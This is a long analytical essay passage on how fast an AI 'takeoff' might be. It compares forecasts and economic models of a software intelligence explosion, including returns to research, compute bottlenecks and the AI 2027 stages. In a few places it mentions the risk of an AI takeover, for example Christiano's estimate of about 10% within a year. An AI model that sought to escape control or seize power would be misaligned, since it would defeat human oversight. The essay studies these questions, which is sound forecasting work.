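A continuous curve can still be very steep, so continuity alone doesn't tell us whether takeoff would last days or years. In a 2023 framework, Davidson tried to estimate the slope. He assumed that some amount of compute would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020. In the full report, on Open Philanthropy's website, he defines this as an amount with which experts could have succeeded after two to five years of experiments. His median guess is 10^36 operations, far beyond any training run of the time. Better algorithms lower the requirement each year, while bigger budgets and cheaper chips raise the amount of compute developers can afford. AI that can do part of the research then speeds up both trends.

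The length of takeoff, on Davidson's clock, is the number of tenfold increases in effective compute between the 20% and 100% marks, divided by the number of tenfold increases per year. Davidson's tentative estimates give three cases:

| Case | Effective compute needed to get from 20% to 100% | Growth per year | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10 times as much | 100-fold | 6 months |
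| Median | About 3,000 times as much | 20-fold | About 3 years |
| Conservative | 100 million times as much | 3-fold | 16 years |

An argument similar to Yudkowsky's suggests the gap could be small. Humans have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees. If even a chimpanzee bred for office work couldn't do 20% of our tasks, tripling the size of an AI model might take it from below 20% to 100%. A model three times as large also needs about three times as much data, so training it takes roughly ten times the compute. Davidson gets a similar answer from the weak correlation between brain size and IQ, which implies that tripling brain size would add about 60 IQ points.

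Both comparisons treat intelligence as a single scale, as Davidson concedes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. AI may instead do some tasks early because it has read so much and never gets tired, but remain bad at others for decades. Machines may already do more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most people farmed, but the methods that achieved this did not bring anyone close to automating the rest.

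The length of takeoff also depends on how fast developers cross the gap. By the time AI can do 20% of tasks across the economy, Davidson expects it to do 20% to 40% of the cognitive work in AI research, which would speed up that research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. The speedup grows as AI does more of the work, and in the simulations it shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

Davidson's stated odds, which assume that human-level AI arrives by 2100, depend heavily on the clock and on how hard human-level AI is to build:

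| Chance that takeoff lasts less than | Tasks across the economy | Tasks in AI research | Tasks across the economy, if human-level AI needs 100,000 times less compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | | |
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

Davidson calls the 10% chance of a takeoff in under three months especially shaky. A separate estimate, of about 15% for a takeoff that takes less than a year and involves no sudden jump, is more informative. Developers could speed up progress this much partly by moving a much larger share of the world's chips onto a single training run, which they could do quickly but only once.

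Even the aggressive case would take much longer than days. To cover a tenfold gap in a week, developers would have to double effective compute about every two days. But these odds mostly concern the years of partial automation. Davidson guessed only that the period after AI can do everything would last less than a year, because so much AI labor would be available for research. The numbers in the table are therefore all compatible with a takeoff in days, if takeoff is measured from the point when AI can do everything.

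### The stages in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project has studied that later stretch more closely. In its *AI 2027* scenario, AI first automates coding, while people still decide what to try. It then acquires research taste, the judgment about which experiments are worth scarce computing power, and matches the best human researchers before becoming superintelligent. The project's December 2025 model keeps this order. Discussing the project's latest forecasts, Mowshowitz notes that research taste is the main reason developers still need people. How quickly AI acquires it therefore largely determines when the last stage starts.

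Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 guesses imply a length for that last stage. Over the first 19 years' worth of work, they expected the speed-up from AI to rise from 25 to 250, and over the remaining 95 from 250 to 2,000. Suppose it rises by a constant percentage with each year's worth of progress. A stretch of L years, over which the speed-up goes from a to b, then takes

time = L × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a).

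| Stretch | At the median distance | At the low end of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher to one vastly better than any person | 19 years of work in 3.6 months | 2.3 years of work in 13 days |
| From there to superintelligence | 95 years of work in 1.9 months | 2.4 years of work in 1.5 days |

The median total is five and a half months. The first stretch is only a sixth of the distance but takes about two thirds of the time, because the speed-up is still modest. At the low ends of Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates for both distances, the total is about two weeks. That is close to days, but it requires both distances to be far shorter than they think likely while the speed-ups stay as large.

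More recent forecasts by Lifland and colleagues also suggest a short last stage. They expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, so they evidently consider a gap of less than a year quite likely.

Greenblatt expected such systems to arrive later but held much the same view of the gap. In August 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031, and AI that beats every human at any job around 2033. Yet he thought the second would probably follow the first within a year. These forecasts are consistent because the distance between two median dates can exceed the median wait between the events. For example, if automation is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2031 or 2036, and the next milestone follows after six months, three years or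 one year respectively, the median dates are 2031 and 2034, three years apart, but the median wait is one year. Readers who subtract one published forecast from another can therefore easily overestimate how long the forecaster expects takeoff to last.

The title *AI 2027* caused a similar confusion. Kokotajlo's median date for human-level AI was 2029 when he spoke to the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez, so the scenario described a plausible fast path, not the date he considered most likely.

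### Years of progress in months or less

By September 2026, this view had spread well beyond a small circle of forecasters. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an explosion as AI compressing advances that would otherwise take years "into months or less". Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, so they see the subject up close and also have a stake in it.

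The proposed mechanism is a growing workforce of AI researchers. A leading developer now employs thousands of human researchers. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI reached expert level and cost about as much to run as it does today, that developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. These AI researchers would find ways to make AI cheaper and better, which would enlarge the workforce further. Even if efficiency improved only at its current pace, the workforce would grow 100-fold over months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

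Much of the evidence that AI can do this work comes from the developers. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Chan and colleagues think AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it.

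They are more cautious about what follows. Good ideas may get harder to find, experiments may need more chips and data than anyone has, a few tasks may be hard to automate, and long training runs may set a minimum time for each new model. They find the evidence on these obstacles mixed and sometimes missing, and conclude that an explosion is consistent with what is known. They think the gains from automation had not yet reached the level needed to start one, though newer systems were probably getting close.

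"Months or less" could include days, but their one worked example is much slower. If returns to research stay as high as historical data suggest, and nothing else slows progress, it becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's progress then takes five weeks. Making five years' progress in a week would require a 260-fold speed-up, which is 26 times as large. The feedback might produce that speed-up later, but by then a good deal of the takeoff would already have happened, over many months.

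### Gradual progress on a short timeline

A gradualist can think superintelligence may be near. In a 2023 interview with Patel, Christiano gave fairly long timelines, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040 of AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around a star. But in November 2026, he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if developers did not slow down. Patel's summary describes such a system as powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation but was speaking for himself, put the risk of an AI takeover within the year closer to 10% than to 1%.

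He presents these figures as judgments, not as the output of a model. In the first of three public lectures that month, which Christiano and Wiblin (2026) reproduce in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he said that no quantitative model or comparable class of past events could settle the probability of a takeover.

Christiano changed his judgment mostly because of recent acceleration, including METR's estimate for Anthropic. AI's progress in mathematics was the other big influence. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that AI produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than the field had made in the previous decade. He asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing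 power, but companies are also investing far more in automating it.

None of this requires the sudden jump that he argued against in 2018. He now thinks AI might make ten years' worth of progress in one year, or about ten weeks' worth in a week. That pace is alarming for anyone who has to regulate the technology, but it is a takeoff in months or a year, starting from systems that are already very capable and attracting enormous investment.

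Some gradualists also argue that short timelines make a gradual takeoff more likely, a position that *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* attributes to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Bostrom's hardware overhang gives one reason to agree, because the later someone finds the crucial algorithm, the more chips will be available to run it. In Davidson's model, however, short timelines make a fast takeoff more likely. If human-level AI needs less compute, it arrives sooner, while developers can still expand their training runs quickly, and the chance of a takeoff in under a year rises from 25% to 40%. Both arguments could hold, since a short timeline may reduce the potential for a sudden jump and still make continuous progress faster.

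Short timelines also create a problem for Christiano's test, which counts a takeoff as slow only if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. Suppose superintelligence arrives in late 2027 and output doubles during 2029. The four-year doubling would have had to start by the beginning of 2025, and growth since then has been far below the required 19% a year. Only a long delay between superintelligence and its economic effects, like the slow adoption that Davidson expects, would leave time for the four-year doubling. So Christiano could be right that every powerful AI has a slightly weaker and very useful predecessor, and the takeoff would still count as fast under his test.

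## The case for years or longer

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about the years before an intelligence explosion, but both expect one. Other writers doubt that AI research will ever produce one, or think that the rest of society will limit its effects. Takeoff will last years or decades if AI research never explodes in this way. If society is the only limit, takeoff could still finish in days, though its effects on the world might take years to appear.

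### Many parts and many teams

The 2008 debate on the blog Overcoming Bias, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, opens with Hanson's imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep its improvements to itself and use each one to build better tools, until its costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

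The closest real example Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build tools that made it better at building tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed an audience in San Francisco the first computer mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Few people have understood a new technology so early or in such detail, yet the tools never made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped it much, because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. An AI whose abilities come from many separately built parts would have the same problem.

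Yudkowsky replied that competitors differ in "recursivity", or how fast their output feeds into their next round of work. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Hanson wasn't sure what Yudkowsky meant by the word. He also doubted that AI would have more "cumulative advantage", in which past wins make the next win easier, than a team of people with good tools.

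A better reply now is that if a developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, as Chan and colleagues calculate, it would have its own large community. Suppose the next big advance needs 10,000 small insights. If they are independent, a million AI researchers can look for all of them at once. But if 200 of the insights must be found in sequence, each depending on a day-long test of the one before, the advance takes 200 days however many researchers there are. Hanson's point about small insights therefore counts against a takeoff in days to the extent that the insights have to come in order.

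Hanson's point about how innovations spread has less to do with speed. He listed factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead. A design that depends on a few crucial choices widens the gap, while leaks, shared standards and reliance on suppliers narrow it. Our form of life seems to have wiped out all its rivals, but farming and industry produced much less lopsided results, which Hanson put down mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky agreed that these factors matter. But they mostly determine who benefits from a fast takeoff. If every developer learned of each improvement within a day, no single project would get far ahead, and the field as a whole would probably move faster.

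In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson argued that very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for a long time are each quite rare, so a technology with all three properties should be rarer still. One reader answered that the first two go together, because an AI able to improve itself would make fast and perhaps lumpy progress. If one technology in ten had each property, independently of the others, one in a thousand would have all three, but if every broad technology were also lumpy, one in a hundred would. A takeoff in days also doesn't require long secrecy, though a takeover by one project might.

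Hanson also appealed to history. By his count, no more than three bursts of mutual improvement have had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth, and large parts of the existing world sped up together. He estimates from past transitions that the next one would take roughly a decade. (He is no pessimist about growth, and thinks the economy might eventually double in weeks or months.)

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions whether this trend can be extrapolated. To predict whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would cause human extinction, we would work out the explosion's effects, and past growth rates would be little help. The criticism is fair, since three cases can't rule out a fourth that works differently. In the discussion of that piece, Hanson argued that an AI's superintelligence can't explain why its owners missed its early growth, because it wasn't yet superintelligent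 then. A reader replied that developers often don't know what a model can do until well after they have trained it. Owners would probably notice the growth if it took two years, but if it took two days, they might still be running their first tests.

### Chollet's frictions

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) cites François Chollet among the critics who expect basic constraints or diminishing returns to prevent an explosion. Chollet's essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* argues first that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive long on the sea floor, and a child who grows up without human company doesn't learn to talk, let alone do science. Much of a scientist's ability comes from language, books, instruments and colleagues. So improving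 the brain alone would soon stop helping, and improving everything around it takes a whole civilization a long time.

Chollet's other argument is that self-improving systems already exist and do not explode. Science produces better instruments and computers, which help produce more science. The resources going into it have grown exponentially, yet Chollet judges that progress has been roughly linear. He attributes this to obstacles that grow along with the system. Early researchers make the easy discoveries, bigger fields are harder to coordinate, and newcomers must study longer before they can contribute. In the podcast episode *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023), Hanson similarly argues that companies are already "superintelligences" and improve only slowly.

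Chollet's argument that intelligence depends on its surroundings applies less to an AI inside an AI company than to a lone brain. Such an AI starts with much of what civilization has written down, and it has access to the code it would need to improve. It would have a harder time mastering medicine or engineering, where much of the knowledge comes from handling physical things. So dependence on surroundings could slow the last stage of takeoff, to superintelligence at virtually all cognitive tasks, without slowing AI research much.

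AI would also avoid some of the frictions of human research. A trained model can be copied with everything it has learned, whereas every new physicist has to study for years and a company can't copy its best engineer. Past scientific discoveries also didn't directly create more scientists, but a discovery that reduces the computing power AI needs lets a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips. Progress might still not accelerate, since good ideas could become scarcer faster than the workforce grows, but these differences make the history of science a doubtful precedent.

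Sceptics have applied the same reasoning to recent data. The economist Noah Smith summarizes several of their arguments in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* Ramez Naam argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process, and that each gain in ability should speed up research less than the last. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more. Their economic model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. Smith contrasts these arguments with METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic. Faster progress is compatible with rising costs, because a developer can move faster while paying more for each step. But rising costs are a more serious problem for a takeoff lasting days than for one lasting years, because the developer wouldn't have time to keep buying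 chips to make up for scarcer ideas.

### Fast capabilities, slow institutions

Some people who expect slow effects also expect AI to keep improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative but think that human and organizational change will determine how quickly it affects society. They criticize both AI executives who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They then ask how to make trials faster, for instance by doing more of the testing in computer simulations.

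This position grew out of the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, which compared AI to electricity and the internet and argued that in fields where mistakes can kill people, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. In a partial reply, Smith argues that new technologies often reach a threshold of usefulness at which adopting them makes economic sense, and that local productivity gains then come quickly. He cites research on electrification and on machines with built-in computing.

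But research inside a laboratory can be fast even if adoption outside it is slow. A developer can set a new model to work on its own code without waiting for a hospital, regulator or customer to agree. Patel, whose argument Smith quotes, estimates that an automated researcher would work about ten times as fast as a person and never stop, so each week it would do roughly 50 times as much work, or about a year of one person's work. Experiments would still have to wait for chips. An AI could go from human level to superintelligence within the first month of a five-year trial of a drug it had helped to design.

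AI laboratories depend on money from outside. One startup founder told Field and colleagues that AI companies have to raise another $20 billion every year, and that they need growing revenue to do it. If customers were slow to adopt AI, developers might have to buy fewer chips, which could delay full automation of research. But once research was fully automated, a week-long takeoff would be over before the next round of fundraising.

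Narayanan (2026) accepts much of this. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, he defended the "normal technology" view "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. He separately denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, but that claim is about jobs and could be true even if takeoff lasted a week.

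Kapoor and colleagues make one argument about AI research itself. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If research depends on judgment that AI still lacks, people will have to stay involved, and progress can't go much faster than they do. Patel answers that AI research resembles mathematics, because developers can check results and give AI thousands of rounds of practice. Either way, the rejected papers are evidence about when AI will be able to take over research, but little evidence about how fast research would go afterward.

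Disappointing results in ordinary jobs don't settle this question either. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive, but still expects superintelligence by 2030.

### Erdil's forecast

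Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is sceptical about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI makes ever better use of a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. This requires the feedback loop inside the laboratory to continue through many tenfold improvements before it stops. Erdil discussed the idea with Kokotajlo on 27 November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by Patel (2026). He thinks the evidence is too weak to make an explosion likely, and put the chance at 10% to 20% over the next three years. In Patel's summary, Erdil gives around a 20% chance that an explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

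Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He can think it is as likely to come after that date as before and still give an early explosion a 20% chance. He expects AI to keep improving in the meantime. By the end of 2027, he expects it to be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Erdil's 2040 date for full automation doesn't indicate how long takeoff would last. His doubts about the feedback loop are more relevant, because a takeoff in days would almost certainly have to come from software. Even the software explosion he considers unlikely would be much slower than a takeoff in days. His example is ten years of progress in six months, a 20-fold speed-up, whereas five years of progress in a week needs a 260-fold one. At a constant 20-fold speed-up, those five years would take three months. Most of his 10% to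 20% probability is therefore for a takeoff in months, with only a small part for one in days.

Kokotajlo replied that AI research is slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027. He expects today's weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear fairly quickly once that happens. This answers the objection that current models learn badly, but he assumes that automation would greatly accelerate research, which Erdil doubts. Their forecasts are still closer than they look, because Erdil gives an explosion a 20% chance, and evidence four times as likely if one is coming as if it isn't would move him to 50%. Patel reports that both think the world needs a plan in either case.

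### How AI researchers divide

Field and colleagues interviewed a wider group in August and September 2025. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had worked at one before. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered 14 core questions about how AI might automate AI research, what companies would do with such AI, and how to handle the risks. One of the questions was whether participants expected an intelligence explosion.

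Sixteen of the interviews contain technical doubts about explosive growth, though only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI.

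Opinion was divided mainly between companies and universities. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections to AI progress repeatedly proved wrong. Sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress, and company researchers themselves noted that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies. One doctoral student said that academics who raise the subject risk looking like "a bit of a crackpot". Neither side's confidence is strong evidence, because people's views so closely matched where they worked.

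The sample wasn't random, and the interviews took place before the advances of 2026. None of the core questions was about how long takeoff would last, so the division between companies and universities isn't about whether it would take days or years. One participant from a company thought self-improvement was already happening and would continue gradually.

The interviews also bear on Hanson's expectation that innovations will spread. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected them to release it. The usual reasons for expecting internal use were that a release would help competitors and use up scarce chips. A few participants doubted that companies could keep such an advantage for long, because staff change jobs, spies steal secrets and rivals make the same discoveries. But if companies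 did keep their best models to themselves, even for a few months, publicly available AI would be a poor guide to how fast their research was going.

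## Whether automated research would speed itself up

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about what would happen inside a laboratory once AI did all the research. Most of the quantitative argument about a software intelligence explosion relies on a simple model from economics, which compares the growth of the AI workforce with the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### A growing staff and harder problems

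Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, illustrates the model with an imaginary laboratory. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes three papers and the one after that takes four and a half. Two researchers finish the three papers in 1.5 months, and four researchers finish the next four and a half in about 1.1 months. The doublings keep getting shorter, and in the model the number of researchers becomes infinite eight months after the start.

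Suppose instead that the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18. The doublings then last two months, three months and four and a half months, so progress slows. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the staff, so progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

Chan and colleagues give the general version as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of research labor. The exponent λ measures how much extra labor helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, the gain is smaller because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

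Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more research labor, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ.

Each doubling of the software takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. As the software improves, the growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, giving exponential growth, and falls if r is below 1. In the imaginary laboratory, r is about 1.7 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

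Progress that is slowing can still be fast for a while. In another of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes about 30 times better within a year. If r is 3 instead, the four doublings after the first month take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### Estimates of r from past research

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates any research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Ho and Whitfill (2025) did this for three fields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured effort by counting published papers, and progress by how quickly algorithms had become more efficient. Their central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.9.

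The intervals around those estimates are wide. For computer vision, the central estimate is 1.26, with a 90% interval of 0.73 to 2.09. For reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error, the interval is 0.38 to 2.71. Only the interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21 around an estimate of 1.89, lies entirely above 1. Eth and Davidson also report earlier estimates for other kinds of software, including 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, so r evidently varies a lot between fields.

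Counting papers misses some of the research effort. For example, language models use a technique that researchers first developed for computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves that work out. If the missing effort grew more slowly than the counted effort, the true r is higher than the estimate.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's staff and computing budget from 2022 to 2025. With compute weighted at two thirds and staff at one third, research input grew at a continuous rate of about 1.15 a year, while algorithmic efficiency grew at about 1.1. Dividing the efficiency rate by the input rate gives an r of about 0.96, this time just below the threshold. This method has a similar flaw, because OpenAI also uses ideas from researchers it doesn't employ.

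### Nineteen months to reach a one-day doubling

Chan and colleagues based their example of a tenfold speed-up within a year and a half on the paper-based estimates. Averaging the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency. Nine doublings take about 17 months and are slightly more than enough for the tenfold speed-up.

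Their calculation stops there. The last two rows of this table continue it at the same 76%:

| Doublings completed | Improvement in software | Time since full automation | Length of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 4.5 months |
| 5 | 32-fold | 14.0 months | 5 weeks |
| 9 | 512-fold | 17.2 months | 12 days |
| 14 | 16,000-fold | 18.3 months | 3 days |
| 18 | 260,000-fold | 18.6 months | 1 day |

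After the eighteenth doubling, the infinite number of doublings left in the model take about four days in total. So the model does contain a takeoff in days, but only as the end of a takeoff that lasts nearly 19 months from full automation. When a week remains, the software is already about 65,000 times better than the software that first automated research.

The equation is also least reliable in the last four days. As Ho and Whitfill point out, economists designed it for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year. It sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so an infinite staff would make infinite progress at once, without waiting for any experiment to finish. It also sets no minimum time for a round of improvement, a problem Ord has examined.

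The 17-month figure depends on λ as well as r. It assumes a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the staff makes research 2.6 times as fast, even though a bigger staff should duplicate more work. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, uses a λ of 0.6. With that value and the same r, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and progress takes about three years to become ten times faster. If r is only slightly above 1, progress speeds up very little with each doubling. With r at 1.07 and λ at 0.6, a tenfold speed-up takes about 85 doublings, which is probably more than software has room for.

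### The jump at full automation

Chan and colleagues' example starts at today's pace, but their own estimate of the AI workforce suggests that its arrival would make an immediate difference. OpenAI's chips for running models can generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues treat each run as one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

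This assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models, and that none of OpenAI's chips would be serving customers. Eth and Davidson warn that the first AI able to do the whole job might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, though the AI should need less computing power as the software improves. A large workforce would also have to share the computing power available for experiments. If 20 million AI researchers replaced 2,000 people, each would have one ten-thousandth as much as each person had.

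Davidson and Houlden estimate the net effect. They imagine replacing every human researcher at a company with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, giving 900 times as much labor. Five AI researchers surveyed about this scenario expected overall progress to be 2 to 20 times faster. Their average answer implies about a tenfold speed-up in software progress. Asking about each source of the gain separately gave a 28-fold speed-up, and a simple economic formula gave a 15-fold speed-up.

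Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, because weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements. An initial speed-up shortens every step of Chan and colleagues' example by the same factor. With an eightfold speed-up, the first doubling takes 17 days, doubling times fall to one day after about ten doublings instead of 18, and the whole climb takes ten weeks. With a 32-fold speed-up, the whole climb takes 18 days. A large enough initial speed-up could therefore bring the entire takeoff close to a timescale of days, if r stayed at 1.4 throughout.

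### Limits on how far software can improve

Davidson and Houlden don't expect r to stay constant, because software can't improve forever. They guess that the first AI able to automate research could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient (6 to 16 orders of magnitude) before reaching a practical limit. Part of this range comes from comparing the AI's training with human learning. They suppose that training the AI takes about 10^28 operations, while a person's lifetime of learning takes perhaps 10^24. After allowing for uncertainty, they put this gap at 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

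The other four to ten come from possible improvements on human learning, such as better teaching material and learning methods that a biological brain can't use. Davidson and Houlden call this distance a "massive remaining uncertainty". It equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace, counting both chips and software.

In their model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. With this added to Chan and colleagues' example and the limit 11 orders of magnitude away, r drops below 1 after about ten doublings, and no doubling takes less than about 26 days. An eightfold initial speed-up cuts the shortest doubling time to about three days. The fastest week then contains two doublings, or about nine months of software progress at the starting pace. With a 32-fold speed-up, it contains about three years of progress at that pace. A higher initial r or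 a more distant limit would allow faster progress, but a takeoff in days needs several of these numbers to be favorable at once.

Davidson and Houlden's own starting value for r, 1.2, is the result of several adjustments:

| Consideration | Running estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Past gains in the efficiency of training image-recognition software | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
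| Developers also improve models after pre-training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't move to larger hardware to find new gains | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out before full automation | 1.2 |

Every adjustment is bigger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, so the simulations draw r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6. With that range, progress has about a 60% chance of accelerating after the initial jump.

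Davidson and Houlden estimate that a software intelligence explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of overall AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. They put the chance of at least ten years' progress in four months at about 10%. That would be a 30-fold speed-up, and five years of progress in a week would require a 260-fold one. They rule out averaging even a 30-fold speed-up over a full year unless AI finds a radically different way to make progress. Their simulations hold compute constant, which makes their estimates of a year's progress conservative but matters little over a week.

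### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the acceleration

Most paper-based estimates of r come from years when compute for experiments was growing along with the number of researchers. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research input. If the supply of chips stops growing while AI labor multiplies, only the remaining third grows. They say that in the simplest model with both inputs, this divides r by three and puts all their estimates below 1. Chan and colleagues leave compute out of their timetable for simplicity. With Ho and Whitfill's correction, each doubling in their example would take 46% longer than the last: 4.5 months, then 6.6, then 9.6.

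Labor might be even less able to replace chips than this. A formula in Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* implies that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster. At that speed, software alone would take four to five months to deliver five years of overall progress. Davidson doubts the formula, partly because a reader pointed out that the ratio of compute to researchers has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson says this objection is weaker if the scarce resource is experiments close to the size of a leading model.

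Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested both versions on data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily chips can replace researchers, from how many more chips per researcher companies buy when computing gets cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, and an explosion remains possible. If it is below 1, the fixed stock of chips eventually limits progress unless ideas get easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

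Their two versions give opposite answers. The elasticity is 2.58 when they count raw compute, but −0.10 when they count how many near-frontier experiments a company can run. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are no use without extra experiments. The results differ because each operation has become much cheaper while the leading models, and the experiments needed to improve them, have grown much larger.

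The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. If that ratio changed over time, both results could be wrong. The first, more favorable estimate is also less secure than it looks. It falls from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when they calculate the price of compute differently, although they describe the results of their checks as similar to the main ones.

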